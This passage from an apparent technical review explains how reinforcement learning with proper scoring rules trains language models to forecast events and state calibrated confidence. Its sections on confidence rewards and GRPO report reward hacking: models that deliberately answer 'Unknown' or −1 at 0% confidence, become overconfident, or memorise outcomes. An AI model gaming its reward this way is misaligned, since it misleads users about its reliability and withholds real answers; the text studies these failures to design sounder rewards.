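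On questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, the model's average baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened rose from 65% to 69%. Without the research and scenario tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the full system's score before training. The quality of the evidence therefore mattered at least as much as the training. One weakness of the test is that the training questions ran until December 2025, months after the tournament in the second quarter. The model had not seen the test questions, but it could have picked up relevant facts from questions about later events.

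Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. It suggests this is because the Brier score has a limited range, whereas a single very bad rollout can dominate the update under the log score. Log loss is the usual choice in ordinary training because of its steep slope, but this doesn't help with a written forecast because the algorithm doesn't use the slope of the score.

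### Questions that are still open

Both studies relied on old questions, with evidence that somebody else had selected. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided leaked answers by asking about events that hadn't happened yet. At 20:00 each day, the system gave a model 500 questions that should resolve by the following evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The model had to search the web at least once before it gave a probability. The system stored four rollouts per question without rewards. At 20:30 the next day, it looked up the outcomes, filled in the negative Brier scores as rewards and updated the model.

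The system discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their outcomes in time, which would leave about 320 a day. Han and colleagues trained three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters this way for eight days. They then tested the versions saved after each day on the same 500 questions, on the same evening. Accuracy, Brier scores and ECE generally improved from one version to the next. The models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions.

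Rewarding forecasts quickly limits training to questions that resolve soon. A model that trains only on events one day ahead gets no practice with events six months away, and waiting six months for each reward would make training extremely slow. The models could also read prediction-market prices on the web, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up the market's forecast. Han and colleagues leave this possibility for future work.

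### Finding evidence and turning it into a probability

Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, which uses old questions but lets the model run calculations and search a news archive, where it can read only articles published by the forecast date. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events that came after the model's release. Many of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier scores below are on the 0 to 2 scale.

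On 230 later events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top answers from 41.6% to 50.5%. The untrained model did only a little better than dividing the probability evenly among the answers, which would have scored 0.771. The trained model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 with the same tools. On a second benchmark, FutureX, training lowered the score from 0.612 to 0.528. AlphaBet still did much worse than the crowd. It gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did, measured by geometric mean, up from about half before training.

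A forecast can fall short because the model missed important evidence or because it drew the wrong probability from the evidence it had. Ye and colleagues separate the two. Let p_all be the best possible probability given everything in the archive on that date, and p_found the best possible probability given only what the model found. For a yes-or-no question on the short scale, the expected shortfall is

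average of (p_all − p_found)² + average of (p_found − q)².

They call the first term the information gap and the second the reporting gap. Suppose the articles a model found support a probability of 60%, but the model's forecast is 90%. The full archive would support 80% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. The information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.13. Comparing 90% directly with 80% and 40% gives the same total, since the average of 0.1² and 0.5² is 0.13. The total splits this way for the same reason that Nora's extra information lowered her score in the section on rankings.

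The reward reflects only the total, so training can reduce either gap, and nobody can observe p_all or p_found for a real event. Ye and colleagues therefore tested the two skills in different combinations. They saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave both sets to four models that couldn't search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores.

| Model that makes the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
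|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model, including the two from other companies, did better with the articles AlphaBet found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. AlphaBet had therefore learned to find evidence that is useful in general. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the improvement in this test came from converting evidence into probabilities better.

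More than half of that larger part has little to do with evidence. With no articles, AlphaBet still scored better than the untrained model by about 0.035. Its score of 0.765 was close to the score for an even split, while the untrained model's 0.801 was worse than an even split. Training seems to have made the model, among other things, less confident when it has little information.

### Several forecast dates for one event

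AlphaBet forecasts the same event on about four dates, and one outcome determines the reward for all of them. This still rewards honest forecasts, since a sum of proper scores is itself proper. Suppose a bill's chance of passing is 30% as of March and 80% as of May. If it passes in June, higher forecasts score better on both dates, but averaged over the possible outcomes, forecasts of 30% in March and 80% in May score best.

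To measure the benefit, Ye and colleagues trained another version with the same 1,028 events but only one date for each. It scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the version with several dates. The difference was largest for early forecasts:

| Time before the question closed | Improvement from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
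| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

The two versions had the same number of rollouts per training step, but the one with several dates trained on 3,965 different situations instead of 1,028. The comparison shows that adding dates is a good way to use a limited supply of events. It doesn't show that extra dates are as good as extra events, and they probably aren't, because four forecasts of one event are all scored against the same, partly random outcome.

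A version that could keep notes from one date to the next did no better, with a score of 0.630. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the reward for each date counts only for the rollout on that date, so the model gets no reward for writing a note in March that improves its forecast in May.

### Outcomes or market prices as labels

Developers can also reward a model for being close to the market price instead of the outcome. The reward is then −(q − m)², where m is the price. Prices are available immediately and are much less noisy than outcomes. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, the outcome is always 40 or 60 percentage points away from that probability, while the price in a busy market might be off by 5.

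Levy's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), tested how much the noise in outcomes matters, using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded according to its distance from the correct answer. For a second, the correct answer was treated as a probability and replaced with a random outcome, so 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. A third was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first model answered about 75% correctly, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%. Training on random outcomes therefore did no better than rewarding format alone, and may even have made the model worse.

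Levy saw the same contrast with real events. When trained on outcomes, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, models ended up assigning 50% to every question. When trained on the prices of the 512 busiest Polymarket questions, small models came much closer to the market. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from a log score of 1.66 to 0.42, measured against the market's probabilities, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. This score measures agreement with the market, so it favours models trained to match market prices.

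The thesis shows how little a small model can learn from a few hundred noisy outcomes, but it doesn't show that training on outcomes fails. Turtel and colleagues used 20 times as many questions and got clear improvements from outcomes. Levy also divided the advantages by their standard deviation, and wrote in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

A model rewarded for matching market prices inherits their errors. If a market overestimates unlikely events by 3 percentage points, the model gets the most reward by doing the same. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that it will be hard for a model trained only on prices to surpass the market. They recommend training on prices for kinds of events with few similar cases in the training data, and on outcomes for kinds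 with many.

A rough calculation suggests how many similar questions it takes for outcomes to be a better guide than the market price. Suppose the true probability is 60% and the market is consistently off by 5 points on questions of a certain kind, which is a squared error of 0.0025. The average of n independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.24/n, which falls below 0.0025 once n exceeds 96. If the market is off by only 2 points, it takes about 600 questions.

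Mixing the market price and the outcome in the label is a compromise. If the label is halfway between them, the best forecast is halfway between the price and the true probability. The model then learns half of the market's error, and the variance from the outcome is a quarter of what it would be if the label were the outcome alone. Lee and colleagues describe another mixture, from earlier work by Danny Halawi and colleagues, which counts a forecast as correct if it lies between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct. Because a forecast equal to the price is always correct, this rule does little to move a model away from copying the market.

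A later market price can also serve as the label for an earlier forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance today, and next month's news will move an accurate market to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. Next month's price is still 60% on average, but its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the outcome. The later price reflects news that has arrived since the forecast, and developers can use it before the question resolves.

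### When luck rewards bad reasoning

A high reward makes the whole rollout more likely, including any mistakes in its reasoning. Suppose one rollout misreads an article about a bill in parliament and says 90%, while another reads it correctly and says 40%. If the bill passes, training reinforces the misreading. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may reinforce shortcuts in this way. Lee and colleagues contrast forecasting with maths and programming, where it is nearly impossible to get the right answer without sound steps. On a yes-or-no question, though, a forecaster can do well by picking a side and claiming near-certainty.

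Over many questions, the Brier score corrects misreadings that lead to a bad probability. If the true probability is 40%, a rollout that gives 90% has an expected reward 0.25 lower than one that gives 40%. But the score doesn't penalize poor reasoning that leads to a good number. A model that writes nonsense and then gives the base rate gets the same reward as one that reaches the base rate by careful argument, and it may do better than one that studies the evidence and overreacts to it.

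There is some evidence that this happens. Without extra penalties, one of Turtel and colleagues' models began mixing Chinese into its English reasoning and writing broken sentences, while still giving probabilities. They had to deduct points for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations. In Levy's maths test, lucky outcomes may have reinforced wrong arithmetic, though the difference from the format-only model was small. In the open recipe from Thinking Machines, GLM-5.3 improved the most while writing only about 100 tokens per forecast, so a better score doesn't require much visible reasoning.

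AlphaBet's results suggest that its training did more than reinforce lucky habits, at least in research, because the articles it found also helped models from other companies. None of these experiments directly measured whether the models' reasoning had become sounder.

One response is to reward good reasoning separately. Lee and colleagues suggest having another model grade the reasoning, or asking related questions to check that a forecast rests on a consistent view of the event. For an election, a related question might be whether a candidate will lead the polls in October. Han and colleagues object that rewarding the process targets the real goal, an accurate forecast, only indirectly. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that an agent's conclusion may not follow from the steps it wrote down, however coherent they look. A grader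 that sees only the text could therefore reward a convincing explanation that had little influence on the forecast.

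## Scoring an answer and a confidence together

Most of the questions in the last section gave the model an event or a list of outcomes, and it only had to supply probabilities. On an open question, such as who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine, the model has to name an answer and state its confidence, the probability that this answer is right. The scoring rule grades the confidence, but the model chooses the answer, so it can improve its score by picking one whose correctness is easy to predict. For example, it can give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero.

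Let p now be the chance that the model's answer is right, and q its stated confidence. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Paying for correctness alone

Developers usually train models to answer questions by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is right, so a model does best by giving the most likely answer, and a wild guess never does worse than admitting ignorance. The stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

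Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Answering these factual questions requires combining information from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. On test questions with both paragraphs, it was right 63% of the time, but when asked for its confidence, it nearly always answered 90% or more. For example, it gave a wrong name with 100% confidence for the winner of a 2018 oceanography award.

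Rewarding only the Brier score is worse, because an absurd answer with a confidence of 0% always gets a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues continued training their model with this reward, it began to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. Its accuracy, Brier score and ECE were all exactly 0.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues combine the two in a method they call RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

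reward = y − (q − y)².

For an answer given with confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. At 70% confidence, the reward is 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one. At 0% confidence, it is 0 either way.

The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as in the first section, so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected score by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. That expected score is p², which increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. If one candidate has a 40% chance of being right and another 30%, stating those probabilities gives expected scores of 0.16 and 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence scores 0.

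### Why the log score invites deliberate errors

Replacing the Brier score with the log score keeps the incentive to state an honest confidence, but the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This expected reward is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right. The model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculate that a deliberate error scores higher whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates the same problem below 50%.

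| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | Brier score with double weight | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues give the general condition. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus λ, and the model loses S(q, y) under some proper rule. With honest confidence the expected reward is λp − H(p), where H is the arch from which the rule is built. The slope of the arch at p is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), so a likelier answer never earns less if

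S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

The left side is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at a stated confidence of p. For the Brier score it is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit. A model that states 1% loses 4.61 if its answer is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, and a bonus of 1 is too small to offset the difference. Any bounded rule meets the condition with a large enough bonus.

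A developer who prefers the log score can disallow very low confidences. Tan and colleagues divide the score by ln 202, or about 5.3, which satisfies the condition for every confidence of at least 1/203. They also show that only the penalty for unconfident right answers has to be limited. For example, one of their rewards is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This penalizes confident errors without limit but still gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

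### Do models find the exploit?

Damani and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. Under the log score, it soon answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. It kept predicting under RLCR and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

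The instructions had pointed the model to the exploit, though, and the same researchers saw no such collapse on HotpotQA. The model trained with the log score answered correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. However, they tested the log-score model on questions with both paragraphs present, where the incentive to give up is weakest.

Tan and colleagues did find the exploit in ordinary question sets, with a smaller model of 3 billion parameters. On their own version of HotpotQA with missing sources, the accuracy was:

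| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses are largest on hard questions, where the model's best answer most often falls below the break-even chance. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the last two rewards brought accuracy below 0.1%, while accuracy with RLCR stayed within about 2 percentage points of that achieved by rewarding correctness alone. On complete HotpotQA questions, the same two rewards lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The exploit depends on how often the model is unsure, so it may not appear in an experiment on easy questions.

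A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training either. The reward with an unlimited penalty for confident errors passes the theoretical test, but on DeepMath, training with it lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

### What RLCR achieved

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no change in accuracy. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The maths row comes from separate models trained on maths problems, and the last three rows give the HotpotQA models' results on material they had not trained on.

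| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Maths, three sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, average | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| CommonsenseQA, one of the six | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA, one of the six | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

The accuracy figures for HotpotQA have a margin of error of about 3 points, so they don't show that RLCR lowers accuracy there. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, but adding that instruction to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

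CommonsenseQA is an exception. The model trained on correctness alone gives near-certain confidence on every test, and this is nearly accurate on CommonsenseQA, where it is right about nine times out of ten. RLCR's error of 0.30 there must come mostly from underconfidence, since a model that is right 91% of the time has little room for overconfidence. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the error must come mostly from overconfidence. So the RLCR model learned to express doubt, but on unfamiliar material it didn't adjust that doubt enough for the difficulty of the questions.

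It also remained only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its confidences had a Brier score of 0.21. Stating 62% for every answer would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.235, so telling right answers from wrong ones improved the score by only about a tenth.

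### "Unknown" in forty per cent of answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reward to news events in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to generate about 52,000 questions from news articles, most of which had a name or a place as the answer. They then trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give one answer and a probability for each question. A second model judged whether the answer matched the real one.

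Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score to free answers by assuming that the model gives confidence q to its own answer and 0% to every other. On the 0 to 2 scale, a right answer then loses (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses 1 + q², where the 1 comes from the 0% given to the true answer. Subtracting each loss from 1 gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. They call this the Brier score, but it is identical to the RLCR reward, which includes a reward for correctness.

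One paper compared three rewards on 207 questions about July 2025. Rewarding only correctness inflated the model's confidences so much that its average "Brier score" was below 0, worse than the 0 it could get by always stating 0% confidence. The "Brier only" reward, which is RLCR under another name, improved both calibration and accuracy, but in about 40% of samples the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero.

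Under this reward, "Unknown" is never better than an honest guess, but on hard questions it is hardly worse. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average. The bonus of 1 is the smallest that satisfies the condition for the Brier score, so the expected reward, p², stays close to zero when p is small. A guess that is only a few percentage points too confident can do worse than "Unknown", which earns 0. Its expected reward is p² − (q − p)² = q(2p − q), which is negative when the stated confidence q is more than twice the true chance p. A model that states 15% when the chance is 5% earns −0.0075 on average. Until the model has learned to state low confidences accurately, training can therefore push it to stop guessing, and then it no longer produces the occasional right guess from which it could learn.

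Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a second point for correctness, so that

expected reward = p + p² − (q − p)².

The new term doesn't contain q, so honest confidence still gives the highest expected reward, which is now p + p². The 5% guess is worth 0.0525 instead of 0.0025, and it still beats "Unknown" even if the model states 25% confidence. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples. Its accuracy was higher than with either of the other two rewards, and its calibration-sensitive score was as good as before. 207 questions are too few to settle small differences in accuracy, but the drop in "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4% is far too large to be chance.

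OpenForecaster's training used the ordinary Brier score, with no bonus, for the 2,000 yes-or-no questions in its data. Leaving out the bonus is safe for these questions because each one fixes which event the forecast is about.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, addresses the same weakness by reducing the weight of the Brier term to one third. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes (2p + p²)/3, or 0.034 for the 5% guess. The paper also tests a reward that, like OpenForecaster's, always gives at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

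### Who wants an unlikely answer?

Whether a 5% guess should get almost no reward depends on who will use it. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its probability p of being right exceeds a threshold t, and otherwise prefers the model to abstain. A reward that fits this user is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for answering is then p − t, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

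Now let the model state a confidence q, and let every user with a threshold below q take the answer. With users spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a weight of 2, as in the earlier account of the Brier score as a sum of decisions, the total reward is

2 ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer,

−2 ∫₀^q t dt = −q² for a wrong one.

This is the same as the RLCR reward. A 5% guess earns so little because only the few users with thresholds below 5% act on it. The second point for correctness in OpenForecaster's reward amounts to adding users with a threshold of 0, who want the model's best guess however unlikely it is. That suits a forecaster who has to explore possibilities, but a medical chatbot's users might prefer "Unknown" to an unlikely guess.

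Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from technical details, a reward gives no incentive for false confidence or deliberate errors if and only if it is a weighted sum over such thresholds plus a fixed, nonnegative bonus for right answers.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a confidence threshold in the prompt instead of asking the model to state its confidence. The model then either answers or abstains. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 90% threshold, its accuracy was still 9 points below what the user had asked for.

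### Scoring several answers

A single answer doesn't show what probabilities the model would give to other answers. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a probability of 0% for every other answer, as they do, is technically wrong, and they leave scoring several guesses to future work.

If the options are known in advance, the model can assign a probability to each. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how fast a piece of code will run on a graphics processor, with the possible speeds divided into eight bins. The reward is 1 for naming the right bin, plus 1 minus the Brier score of the whole distribution. Since the bins are fixed, the model can't choose an easier event to predict.

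*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) has the model write K different answers to an open question, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences. Honest confidence is again best for each answer. With three answers, each squared error counts for a third, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.034 on average, the same as in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. Repeating an answer makes the whole reward zero. When only one answer can be right, a response whose confidences add up to more than 100% loses a separate reward for following the required format.

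Puri and colleagues tested this with three answers per question. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, one response with three diagnoses averaged 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary single-answer RLCR. The first diagnosis was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but it was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the model has no incentive to put the most likely one first. On programming tasks, however, the first answer was right more often than the single-answer model's, 48% of the time compared with 27%.

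The method did worse on HotpotQA questions that lacked some of the evidence. The three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so the three confidences should have added up to about 27% on average. Instead, the model strongly tended to make them add up to 100%. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, but the model rarely tried them during training, so it never learned to use them.

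## How training can distort an honest scoring rule

A proper reward makes the honest forecast best on average, as long as the rewards reach the model unchanged and the outcomes are correct and not available to it in advance. Training often breaks one of these conditions. An algorithm may rescale the rewards, the questions may give away their answers, or developers may add penalties unrelated to accuracy. The Brier score in the reward formula stays the same in each case, so the problem can't be found by checking the formula alone.

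### Dividing by the spread of rewards

The original form of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This keeps updates similar in size across questions. In forecasting, it also changes which forecast training favours, because the rewards usually vary more under one outcome than under the other.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the rollouts in a group forecast 70% and the other half forecast 90%. The table shows how far ahead the 90% rollouts are.

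| Lead of the 90% rollouts | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Brier reward | +0.08 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| After the division | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

Before the division, the honest rollouts score better on average, because an overconfident forecast loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does. The division makes the gain and the loss equally large. Since the event happens more often than not, training then favours the forecast of 90%.

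Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the general effect. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. In a large group, the division gives the two outcomes weights of about p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀ instead of p and 1 − p. Training therefore pulls the model towards

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

If p is 70% and the spread is twice as large when the event fails, this is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 82%.

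The pull grows as the model's forecasts move in its direction. When the forecasts in a group lie close together around q, the ratio of the two spreads under the Brier score is about q/(1 − q). It is 2 when the forecasts are near 67%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. The target has moved up to 90% by the time the forecasts reach 80%, and to 95% by the time they reach 90%, so the forecasts keep rising toward certainty.

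When forecasts are close together, the division undoes the squaring in the Brier score. A rollout slightly above the group's average gains as much if the event happens as it loses if it doesn't, wherever the group lies between 0 and 1. Scoring by absolute distance creates the same incentive, and under it a forecaster who believes 70% should claim 100%. With only two rollouts per question, this happens even when the forecasts are far apart, because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, the division preserves which reward was larger but not by how much.

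The same division does less harm in mathematics, where most GRPO training began. The correct answer to a problem doesn't vary by chance, so the division rescales the advantages without making a wrong answer look better than a right one. But it changes how much each problem counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula under which raising the success rate by one percentage point counts about five times as much on a problem the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

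### Overconfidence in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the division on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A very simple model learned to choose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. With the division, it ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below. The true probabilities above 50% averaged around 75%, so the 99% forecasts were about 24 points too high on average.

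They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on results from real laboratory experiments. The model had to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The test questions were about genes that didn't appear in training.

| Data | ECE with division | ECE without | Accuracy with division | Accuracy without |
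|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy, measured by how often the forecast is on the right side of 50%, hardly changes, because the division pushes most forecasts further from 50% on the side they were already on. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the fault. Discrimination falls somewhat, because categories at 55% and 95% end up with the same forecast. Given one artificial event that happened and one that didn't, the model trained without the division ranked them correctly 82% of the time, while the model trained with it did so 75% of the time (counting ties as half).

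The size of the error on the gene data depends partly on when training stopped. Bereket and Leskovec measured both versions after the same number of steps, which suited the version without the division. The version with the division had begun to earn less reward on validation questions much earlier, so a developer tracking that reward could have stopped sooner. The model would then have been less overconfident but also less trained.

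Turtel and colleagues saw the same contrast on Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were between 0% and 10% or between 90% and 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were. These shares alone don't prove overconfidence, since some events are almost certain. But many of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and in one response the model gave 100% after writing that it might be missing something.

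The fix is to leave out the division or use an algorithm that doesn't have it. Bereket and Leskovec got good calibration from two such algorithms, PPO and RLOO. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction, while RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other rollouts. Turtel and colleagues point out that a Brier reward can never fall below −1, so there is less need for the division to limit the influence of extreme rewards.

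### More than two possible answers

In Ye and colleagues' extension to questions with several answers, dividing rewards by their spread weights each answer's probability by one over the spread of the rewards when that answer is right. The training target still matches the true probabilities only if all these spreads are equal. If more likely answers have smaller spreads, the target is more extreme than the true probabilities. Otherwise it may be flatter, or may favour a different answer.

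Suppose three answers have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and every rollout gives each answer a probability of about a third. The rollouts differ slightly in how much they give the first answer, and each splits the rest evenly between the other two. Under the Brier score, a rollout that gives the first answer a little more than average gains twice as much when that answer is right as it loses when it is wrong. The first answer is right half the time, so training should raise its probability. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size and cancel out on average, so the model stays at about a third for an answer whose true chance is 50%.

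Ye and colleagues tested the division by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without it, under two rewards. Each version made 3,188 forecasts, and the Brier scores are on the 0 to 2 scale.

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Without | Unusable answers with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

An unusable answer counts as 2, the worst possible score. Such answers account for roughly half the difference in the first row and none of the equally large difference in the second. On questions where both versions gave usable forecasts, the share of correct top answers didn't differ significantly, and according to Murphy's decomposition, most of the harm came from miscalibration. The forecasts in these runs were too extreme. The flattening in the three-answer example is possible in theory, but it didn't dominate in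 this experiment.

### When the model learns what happened

If an event with a 30% chance happens, the forecast that would have scored best is 100%. Training a model on that question once pushes its forecast toward 100%, but other questions with different outcomes balance this push. If the model is trained on the same question many times, it can learn the outcome. Turtel and colleagues write that their model essentially "learns the future" on later passes.

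The harm from repeating training questions depends on the data. The open recipe from Thinking Machines made two passes through its questions and still improved forecasts of later events. Bereket and Leskovec's well-calibrated models made about 15 passes through the gene data and were tested on unfamiliar genes. Developers can detect memorisation, like other overfitting, by scoring forecasts of later events held out from training, and can limit it by stopping early or making a single pass.

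The answer to one training question can also reveal the answer to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that trains on who will win an election and then on who will win the earlier primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then always knows about events up to shortly before each question, so it practises only short-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. Each of their questions came from a different news article, which may have limited the overlap between questions.

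### Leaks in questions and search results

Chandak and colleagues used a language model to write their questions and instructed it not to reveal the answers. More than 40% of the questions they selected still contained the exact text of the answer in the title, background or resolution rule. A second model removed about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a search for the answer text caught the rest.

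They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data:

| Training data | Effect on forecasts of new events |
|---|---|
| 30,000 questions without filtering | Worse than before training |
| 30,000 questions after removing leaks | Better |
| 10,000 questions after all filtering steps | Better still |

The unfiltered questions probably taught the model to look for the answer in the prompt, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. The effect of the other filters is less clear because all 10,000 questions in the last set came from *Forbes*, and the difference in source may also have affected the results.

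Later information is harder to remove from search results. Search engines can limit results by date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that these limits are unreliable. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Websites update old pages without changing the date, or show current headlines beside an old article.

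Even a correctly dated page can leak later information through its position in the search results. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 showed the city's Institute of Virology prominently, probably because the ranking reflected what people searched for after the pandemic began. Removing articles that mention later events doesn't fix the ranking. Searching a fixed archive with simple word matching or older models would avoid most of this leakage but would find fewer relevant articles. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and only gave the model articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date. This gap helps guard against misdated articles but also withholds the most recent legitimate news.

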